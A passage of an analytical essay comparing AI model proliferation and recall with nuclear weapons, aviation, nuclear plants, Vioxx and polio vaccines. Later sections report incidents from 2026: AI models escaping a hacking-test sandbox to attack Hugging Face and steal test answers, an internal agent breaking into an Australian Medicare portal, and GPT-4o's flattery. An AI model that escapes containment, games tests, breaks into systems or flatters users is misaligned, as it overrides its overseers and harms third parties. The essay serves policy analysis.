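The years in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because almost every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which is the lasting barrier to a bomb. MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The years also depend on when the count starts. Ord counts six and a half years for the Americans, from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, and the Soviet Union had a small project during the war. Experience doesn't explain the order either, since Britain had people who had helped build the first bomb but took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents and Stalin's determination.

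All of these countries' first tests also succeeded, which is some evidence against a theory that stresses how hard the skill is to acquire. The best example of failure is Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory that opened in 1952. It had access to the documents from Los Alamos, but its first two tests fizzled, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, though, so these failures are little evidence of how hard it is to copy an existing design.

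Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to emphasize judgment. But the minority who favored a ban agreed with them about the skill involved, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists.

A more serious problem is that manufacturers gradually build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first only a few gifted technicians could make it work, but now any trained laboratory can do it with a machine. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that something similar has happened with uranium enrichment, and that even developing countries may now be able to build basic centrifuges. According to MIT News, Kemp found that today's controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. Iraq is the main counterexample. It bought a great deal of advanced equipment in the 1980s but still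 had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

MacKenzie also accepts that knowing a bomb is possible makes the work easier, that civilian nuclear industries teach some of the same skills, and that a group content with a crude weapon might find a shortcut. These objections still leave a modest claim, that the lack of tacit knowledge, which Dennis calls a "show slower", gave other governments time to notice a weapons programme and respond.

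### What a copied model contains

AI developers have tacit knowledge too. Engineers learn from experience which data to use and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, which is one reason companies pay so much to hire them from each other. But using a trained model doesn't require that skill, because the weights contain the result and every copy performs exactly as well as the original. MacKenzie noted in passing that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, whereas a skill may be as hard to recreate as it was to acquire.

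| What leaks | What the recipient still needs | What the recipient ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon design | Fissile material, factories and years of practice | A weapon that may differ from the original |
| A model's weights | Suitable computers and ordinary software | The same model |
| A model's answers | Another model to train, computing power and some skill | A model with some of the same abilities |

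Someone who steals only a model's weights does not learn how to train the next version, so the stolen model falls behind within months, whereas after four years the Soviet Union had an industry that could keep building bombs. But the thief escapes the developer's supervision, including any separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, and can fine-tune away the model's own refusals.

A model can even supply some of the skill that written instructions leave out, for example by answering questions about why an experiment failed. How much this helps depends on the model and on how much of the skill is manual.

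Vermeer doubted that nuclear rules could guide AI policy unless governments found something physical to control. For a hosted model, that could be the computers that hold the weights.

### Theft

The weights of a large model are easy to steal in one sense and awkward in another. Suppose a model consists of a trillion numbers and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a connection that carries a billion bits per second can transmit it in

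8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

That is just over two hours. A machine that only answers text requests doesn't have to send out that much data. If the developer limits it to one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes a thousand days. A busy service sends out a huge amount of text in total, so the limit has to apply to each machine, and the developer has to stop thieves from spreading the theft across many machines. Anthropic began using such limits in 2025.

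*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and breaking into the developer's building. It defines five levels of security for developers, based on the attackers each level should withstand.

| Level | Attackers that it should stop | Approximate effort behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
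| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers should start with fairly ordinary steps: keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer employees access to them, and paying outsiders to try to steal them. The fifth level would require much stricter isolation and new kinds of hardware security. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that no developer could reach it without years of work and help from governments.

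Anthropic's stricter protections of May 2025 correspond roughly to the third level. The company meant them to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted it. They were therefore not meant to stop someone like Fuchs, a sophisticated insider who spied for such a state.

More recent evidence is mixed. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* reported that AI agents run by the security company Cathedral had entered those systems in under 12 hours through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that it exposed no weights and that Cathedral exaggerated the danger. A company guards its weights more closely than its business records, so the intrusion doesn't show that the agents could have reached them. Still, Dario Amodei announced the next month in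 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security.

Spies can also steal the knowledge behind a model. In 2024 American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese companies. As with the documents that Fuchs passed on, the recipient of such files still has to build something.

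### Open release

Most people who have the weights of a powerful model got them legally, from a developer who published them. Developers do this to win users and recruit talent, to let outside researchers study a model, or to weaken a competitor that charges for access. The developers of the hydrogen bomb had no commercial reason to publish its design, and AI Frontiers points out that these incentives to publish make secrecy harder to sustain for AI than for nuclear technology.

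A single developer's decision to publish its weights matters a great deal. If four leading companies guard their weights perfectly and a fifth publishes an equally capable model, anyone can have that level of ability. Security against theft protects the lead of the companies that invest in it, but it can keep a capability scarce only until a competitor publishes a model that has it.

### Distillation

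A company that wants to distill a hosted model collects the model's answers to a large number of prompts, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model on the rest. A million answers of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) would cost only $10,000 at $10 per million tokens. But the company also needs a decent model to start with and the computing power to train it.

Developers can forbid distillation in their terms of service, hide the reasoning behind a model's answers, and look for suspicious accounts. Such accounts are hard to spot because a distiller can divide the work among many of them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than an ordinary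 programmer might use.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026).

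The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second account seems more likely, because these companies also have many skilled researchers and publish methods of their own. If so, blocking distillation would slow them without stopping them, much as better security at Los Alamos would have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

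### How far open models are behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which covered only hacking and related skills.

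These figures measure the time since the public could use a closed model. Developers have their models for weeks or months before release and withhold some of them, so the delay since a capability first existed is longer. Benchmark scores do not measure safeguards, however, and when an open model catches up in ability, its developer does not supervise how it is used.

The gap is tiny by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and China 19 years after. But some later military technologies spread about as fast as AI models do. In Ord's table of dates, the first American intercontinental missile comes only a year before the Soviet one.

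### What a few months are worth

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to lengthen the gap, at least for terrorists and other rogue actors. They propose controlling chips, protecting weights against theft and building safeguards against misuse into the models. They argue that rival states can agree on this much, since the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists. The case is strongest for biological weapons, because one attack could kill many people and preparing a defence may take far longer than preparing the attack.

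Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, thinks this strategy will fail because each capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that governments would need increasingly intrusive controls over more and more people. But the first version of a dangerous capability is usually expensive, and only a few companies have it. Toner calls the time before the capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use that time to prepare defences.

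In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that nonproliferation is nearly unenforceable. They also consider it harmful, because it concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone exposed if the controls fail. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Email filters, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

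Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. That is a good reason to expect hospitals and law firms to change slowly, but criminals don't have to go through an institution's purchasing process. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that attackers also face practical obstacles outside the model, such as obtaining materials, and that defenders should concentrate on those.

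The value of a delay depends on what defenders can finish before it ends. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos in April 2026. If open models are six or seven months behind in hacking, those companies had until about October or November to find and repair the flaws that such a model could exploit. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, though many hospitals and small businesses take longer to install a repair. Defenders would have less margin against a new disease. Covid-19 vaccine development was extraordinarily fast, but regulators first authorized a thoroughly tested vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

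AI Frontiers adds that if open models are good enough for most commercial, military and criminal purposes, controlling the few leading companies will not prevent the most consequential uses. This is a strong objection to relying on secrecy for years, but security is still useful in the meantime. If a spy steals the weights on the day training ends, there is no delay, and so no buffer for Toner's plan to use.

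So all of them have reason to want better protection against theft, and they disagree mainly about open release. If defenders can deal with a new capability in six months, a developer could reasonably withhold the weights for that long and then publish them. If defenders need five years, a six-month delay achieves little, and the developer has to decide whether to withhold the weights indefinitely, knowing that a competitor may publish an equivalent within months.

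## Correcting or withdrawing every copy

Approval, licensing and secrecy all fail sometimes, leaving people already using a flawed product. Somebody then has to notice the flaw, find the units that have it, and repair or withdraw them. Aviation is especially good at this, partly because people in the industry learn from mistakes that hurt nobody.

### From a near miss to a repair

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

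The FAA began collecting reports of such mistakes in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have sent the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and alert the FAA and the industry to hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

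The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes in the United States. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975 because its investigators often had to criticize the FAA, which is part of that department. The board looks for causes and leaves legal blame to the courts, and nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. It can only make recommendations, which the FAA must answer within 90 days but may reject.

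When the FAA decides that a type of aircraft is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or ground every aircraft of that type. A recent case involved the Airbus A320 family. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320's nose dropped without any command from the pilots. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) mentions 15 reported injuries and a diversion to Tampa.

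Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. According to the European regulator, EASA, a software update had introduced the weakness. On November 28 EASA issued an emergency directive, and the FAA sent its own to all known American owners and operators the same day. They had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft flew again, though it could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

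Airbus's recall potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family worldwide, according to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). ch-aviation (2025) reported that mechanics could restore the earlier software on newer aircraft in a few hours at most, but that older ones needed new hardware. By December 1, Airbus counted fewer than 100 aircraft that still needed the fix. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 American aircraft it covers might need work, which would take three hours and cost $255 in labour per aircraft.

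The order came 29 days after the incident, and repairing nearly the whole fleet took three more days. Few repairs are this easy, and a regulator also has to be willing to act. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had the same power to ground those planes but did not use it.

### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They realized what was wrong after about 20 minutes, and the fuel was unharmed because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to send other plants clearer instructions.

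The company had still not done so on March 28, 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators made the same mistake, and this time more than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak. About half the reactor core melted.

A presidential commission criticized the nuclear industry for failing to learn from earlier incidents. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Plants report equipment failures and mistakes to INPO, whose engineers pick out those that could happen elsewhere and tell every member what to do about them. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant to watch people work and check whether the plant has followed INPO's earlier recommendations. INPO then grades the plant, and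 the industry's mutual insurer considers the grade when setting premiums.

Companies don't usually let their peers inspect them like this. The political scientist Joseph Rees summed up why nuclear operators did in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the regulator against all the others. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. And if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute.

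INPO has little formal power, and it criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years to little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators there were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. Peer pressure worked only after the shutdown, when INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board and the company's two top executives soon left.

American reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the NRC had also tightened its rules. Both missed an acid leak at Davis-Besse that had gone on for years. In 2002 workers discovered that the acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

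Outsiders find it hard to judge INPO because its reports are confidential. A campaign group sued the NRC for copies of some of them and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. Confidentiality makes plant operators more candid, but it can let a comfortable consensus go unchallenged. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan, where nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

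AI developers also depend on each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all. Several of the largest agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But sharing is riskier for them than it was for American electricity companies in 1979, which were mostly local monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of how a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it.

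### Vioxx

Drug companies must tell the FDA about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them. American doctors can report side effects but don't have to, and mostly don't. In a 2006 review of 37 studies from several countries, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

A few reports can be enough to reveal a side effect that is rare and striking. But Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, which many older people have anyway. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

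The first strong warning came from a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000. Heart attacks were several times more common in patients on Vioxx than in those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The FDA could not simply order a new warning on the label, so it negotiated with Merck until the label changed in April 2002.

A trial meant to show that Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel established that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on a placebo had such an event, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year. That is one extra event a year for every 139 patients on the drug. About half of the Vioxx patients who had an event would have had one anyway, and doctors could not have told which patients those were.

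Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004, about a week after learning of the result. By then some 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The withdrawal itself went quickly. Merck could reach wholesalers and pharmacies directly, but it had no list of patients, so it relied on doctors and the news to tell them to stop taking the tablets. Because finding the problem had taken five years, Congress in 2007 gave the FDA power to order new warnings and safety studies, and told it to build a system for searching insurance and hospital records for side effects that nobody had reported.

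### What a recall depends on

Correcting every copy of a product requires a list of the copies, a way to reach the people who hold them, and the power to make those people act.

| | Who knows where the units are? | Who can make the holder act? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The national register lists every owner | The regulator can ground the aircraft |
| Power reactor | The regulator licenses each one | The regulator can shut it down |
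| Medicine | Companies can trace batches to pharmacies, but not to patients | The regulator can stop sales, but cannot make patients return tablets |
| Hosted AI model | The developer controls the copies | The developer can change or withdraw them itself |
| Downloaded AI model | Nobody | Nobody, unless the authorities find the holder |

A hosted model is easier to correct than an airliner, because its users don't have to do anything. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had roughly 500 million weekly users. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and some posted examples in which it praised people for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

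The faulty update had reached those users just as quickly. OpenAI had first given it to a small share of users, which can limit such damage, but the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reaction. Such a trial can reveal only the problems that the developer measures, and user reactions are a poor measure of flattery because people do not usually complain about it.

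Developers can also be reluctant to withdraw a model that people like. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. A government may lack clear legal power to force a withdrawal. American officials got Fable and Mythos withdrawn within hours in June 2026, but had to stretch export controls to do it.

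### Weights that people have already downloaded

Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a corrected version, which most businesses will probably adopt, but someone who wants the flaw can keep the old file.

Removing the model from download sites does have some effect, because many programs fetch models automatically from Hugging Face during installation, and many of their users would never look for another copy. Cloud companies can also stop offering the model. A site can block exact copies by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file with that of the banned one. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so this check stops only people who make no effort to avoid it.

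In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face without explaining why. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had found child sexual abuse material in the collection of web images used to train the model. Other users soon put copies of the model back on the site.

Lawmakers have largely accepted that they cannot recall a model's weights after release. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to maintain a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But in the bill's final form, this requirement covered only the copies under the developer's control.

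The alternative is to build what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, by fixing whatever the model could attack, such as flawed software. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could disguise the genetic sequences of toxins, so that companies that make DNA to order might not recognize them. Several of the tools were freely available, so trying to withdraw them was pointless. The researchers worked with suppliers to improve the companies' screening software, and reported in 2025 that it caught about 97% of the altered sequences most likely to work.

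Like recalls, such repairs are difficult because someone has to know where the vulnerable units are. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, published a fix for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax told its staff to install it, but its scans missed a vulnerable system. Hackers got in two months later and stole data on about 147 million people.

### Laws on reporting AI incidents

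A developer can correct only the faults it knows about, and other people can protect themselves only if the developer tells them about those faults. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed rules on reporting serious incidents. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarizes the reporting deadlines.

| Rules | Start | Deadline after the developer learns of an incident |
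|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

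Developers who do not sign the EU code have to show that they comply with the AI Act by other means. In New York, a developer has to report an incident once it has a "reasonable belief" that one occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Most of California's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a single fine there would be less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

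California's definition of an incident matters more than its deadline. Three of the definition's four categories require that someone has already been harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have to report it under the category for such thefts only if it led to death or injury. The EU code requires a report within five days whether or not anyone is hurt.

The first big test came in July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into its computers. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. While taking a test of their hacking skills in an isolated environment, they had escaped through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

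A California official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already explained why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Only the fourth category could apply, and each part of its definition was open to argument. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly to find out whether a report was required, but governments want reports so they can decide what to investigate.

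The state's emergency office replied that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since trivial reports could easily overwhelm officials. But NASA manages to sort through pilots' reports, most of which describe events that hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They also want more detailed reports than current laws require, with more time to file those that are not urgent.

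There is little evidence on whether companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The emergency office must send summaries to the governor and legislature, but the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

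AI also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes without letting airlines limit what it examines. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but they could examine only 18 days of activity. OpenAI had noticed something irregular weeks earlier. The nonprofits also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

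OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The strength of that argument depends on what information reaches the government, and the California law did not require a report on the most alarming incident of its first year.

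### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, citing government documents, that the agent tried and failed to get private data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

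| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| September 11 | Staff read the email | 85 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the portal has a flaw | 89 |
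| September 19 | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 93 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the delay (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). OpenAI later said that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

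OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Airbus and the regulators took 29 days to go from the JetBlue incident to an order covering thousands of aircraft. A five-day deadline like the EU's, running from August 12, would have expired on August 17. But the EU rules did not protect an Australian website, and California's probably did not apply because nobody was hurt. The Australian government now plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

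A deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened the first 55 days. The injuries to JetBlue passengers made it obvious that something had gone wrong, but OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching back through billions of test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. As with Vioxx, somebody had to look for the harm. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, but these need not list every website an agent has entered.

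OpenAI also sent the warning to the wrong place, an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and did not confirm the flaw until the following week. By contrast, the FAA has a name and address for the owner of every registered aircraft in the United States.

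## Hazards that reproduce themselves

A recall works only if investigators find faulty units faster than new ones appear. Unlike aircraft or tablets, a live virus multiplies on its own, so it can cause an epidemic even after a company has recovered every unused dose of a contaminated vaccine. Health authorities have faced this problem with two polio vaccines and have not yet solved it with the second.

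### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose ten people catch a disease with an R of 2. They infect 20 others, who infect 40, and the tenth round of infections alone brings 10,240 new cases. If R is 0.5, the ten infect five, who infect two or three more, and the outbreak ends after about 20 cases. In general,

new cases in round n = starting cases × Rⁿ

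When R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the total number of cases is the starting number divided by (1 − R). At exactly 1, cases continue at a steady level. Above 1, the outbreak grows until it starts to run out of people to infect. Cutting R from 4 to 2 therefore slows an outbreak without stopping it.

Immunity lowers R, because some of the people whom a patient would have infected can no longer catch the disease:

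R = R₀ × (1 − share of people who are immune)

R₀ is the reproduction number, R, when nobody is immune. Estimates for polio are often between 5 and 7. If R₀ is 5 and 85% of people are immune, R is 0.75 and outbreaks die out. If immunity drops to 70%, R doubles to 1.5 and outbreaks grow.

### The Cutter incident

The US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on April 12, 1955. Manufacturers made it by growing dangerous poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde. Cutter Laboratories, a California company, failed to kill all the virus in several batches totaling about 120,000 doses. Roughly 400,000 people, mostly schoolchildren, received Cutter's vaccine within ten days. Some children then developed paralysis, often starting in the arm that was injected, and Cutter recalled the vaccine on April 27.

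By then the virus was spreading in the children's families. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that 100,000 household contacts were exposed, and counts 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths in all. According to Paul Offit, who wrote a history of the incident, 113 of the 164 people paralysed, and five of those who died, had never received the vaccine. If the vaccine had harmed only the people who took it, fewer than a third as many would have been paralysed.

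The outbreak faded by June, so the recall came early enough to keep it fairly small. But the contaminated batches had passed their safety tests, as *Vaccine Hesitancy* notes. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Offit's book, lists several causes, including that manufacturers did not fully understand the process for killing the virus. Clumps of virus could survive the formaldehyde. Cutter had also found live virus in other batches and thrown them away, but it did not have to report this because companies had to report results only for the batches they wanted to sell.

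In May the government suspended the whole polio vaccination programme and inspected the factories. It then required better filtering to remove clumps, more sensitive tests, and evidence that a company could make several batches in a row without live virus. It also greatly expanded the small laboratory that had been supervising vaccines. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* traces modern American rules on vaccine manufacturing to this incident. Salk's vaccine has been safe since, because a properly killed virus cannot multiply.

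### A weakened virus that regains its strength

The oral polio vaccine, which Albert Sabin developed and many countries adopted in the 1960s, contains live viruses weakened by mutations. It is cheap, and volunteers can give it as drops. Because the virus grows in the gut, it makes the gut immune, which the injected vaccine does poorly. Vaccinated children also pass the weakened virus to other people, often immunizing them too. Polio cases fell by more than 99.9% after 1988, mostly because of this vaccine.

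As the weakened virus in oral polio vaccine multiplies, it can lose the mutations that keep it weak. Sometimes this happens within weeks in one vaccinated child, and it used to paralyse an estimated 200 to 400 people a year. Where few people are immune, the virus can also pass from person to person for months and become as dangerous and contagious as wild polio. About 1% of one section of its genetic code changes each year, so laboratories can estimate how long a strain has been circulating.

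The vaccine contained three types of poliovirus. By 2015, type 2 seemed to be doing more harm than good. Nobody had found wild type 2 since 1999, but the vaccine's type 2 strain accounted for more than 97% of the 686 cases of paralysis that health agencies had traced to circulating vaccine strains since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015).

In April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type oral polio vaccine within two weeks with one that contained only types 1 and 3. They had to switch together because children in a country that had stopped using type 2 would soon have little protection against type 2 virus arriving from a country that still used it. *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* reports that countries had been using about 2 billion doses of the old vaccine a year. Manufacturers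 stopped making and shipping it, and officials counted and destroyed the remaining stocks. Countries also added at least one dose of injected vaccine, which protects children from paralysis but does much less to stop them from spreading the virus.

The switch went remarkably well as a recall. In *Study shows "the switch" was a success*, Sutter, who then worked on polio at the World Health Organization, praised the largest and fastest vaccine rollout in history. In the first two years after the switch, outbreaks of type 2 vaccine strains appeared in only four countries.

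#### The outbreaks after the withdrawal

Sutter later helped write the official evaluation, which reached the opposite verdict. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) concluded that "the switch was a failure". The international polio eradication programme (GPEI, 2024) had published an earlier draft for comment, which called the switch an "unqualified failure".

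| Type 2 vaccine strains | January 2010 to April 2016 | May 2016 to spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People paralysed | 318 | More than 3,300 |
| Average per year | About 50 | More than 400 |
| Countries with cases of paralysis | 15 | 43 |

Type 2 poliovirus paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, so 3,300 cases of paralysis imply at least 6.6 million infections. For the same reason, the virus has usually infected a great many others unnoticed by the time one child is paralysed.

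Some strains were already circulating undetected in April 2016, and leftover vials may have started at least one more outbreak. The withdrawal then made conditions worse, because children born after it lacked gut immunity to type 2, so R rose a little each year. To stop an outbreak, health workers needed a vaccine that protects the gut, and the only one they had was the live type 2 vaccine that the world had just withdrawn. A campaign that reached too few children could start a new outbreak. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, laboratories identified 26 new strains in eight years, of which 22 came from vaccine used inside the country. One strain that emerged in Nigeria in 2020 paralysed more than 760 people in 15 countries.

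Molodecky and Sutter mostly blame slow and undersized vaccination campaigns, and leaders who did not recognize how serious the problem was becoming. In the fourth year, when cases rose from 84 to 544, 44% of detections came in places where the next campaign began more than three months after headquarters heard of the virus. Pakistan and Syria ran repeated large campaigns and quickly stopped their early outbreaks. An evaluator who had worked on polio policy during the withdrawal might prefer to blame the execution rather than the plan, but Molodecky and Sutter also criticize the preparations, including shortages of injected vaccine and gaps in immunity. Pakistan's experience is also good evidence that faster campaigns could have worked.

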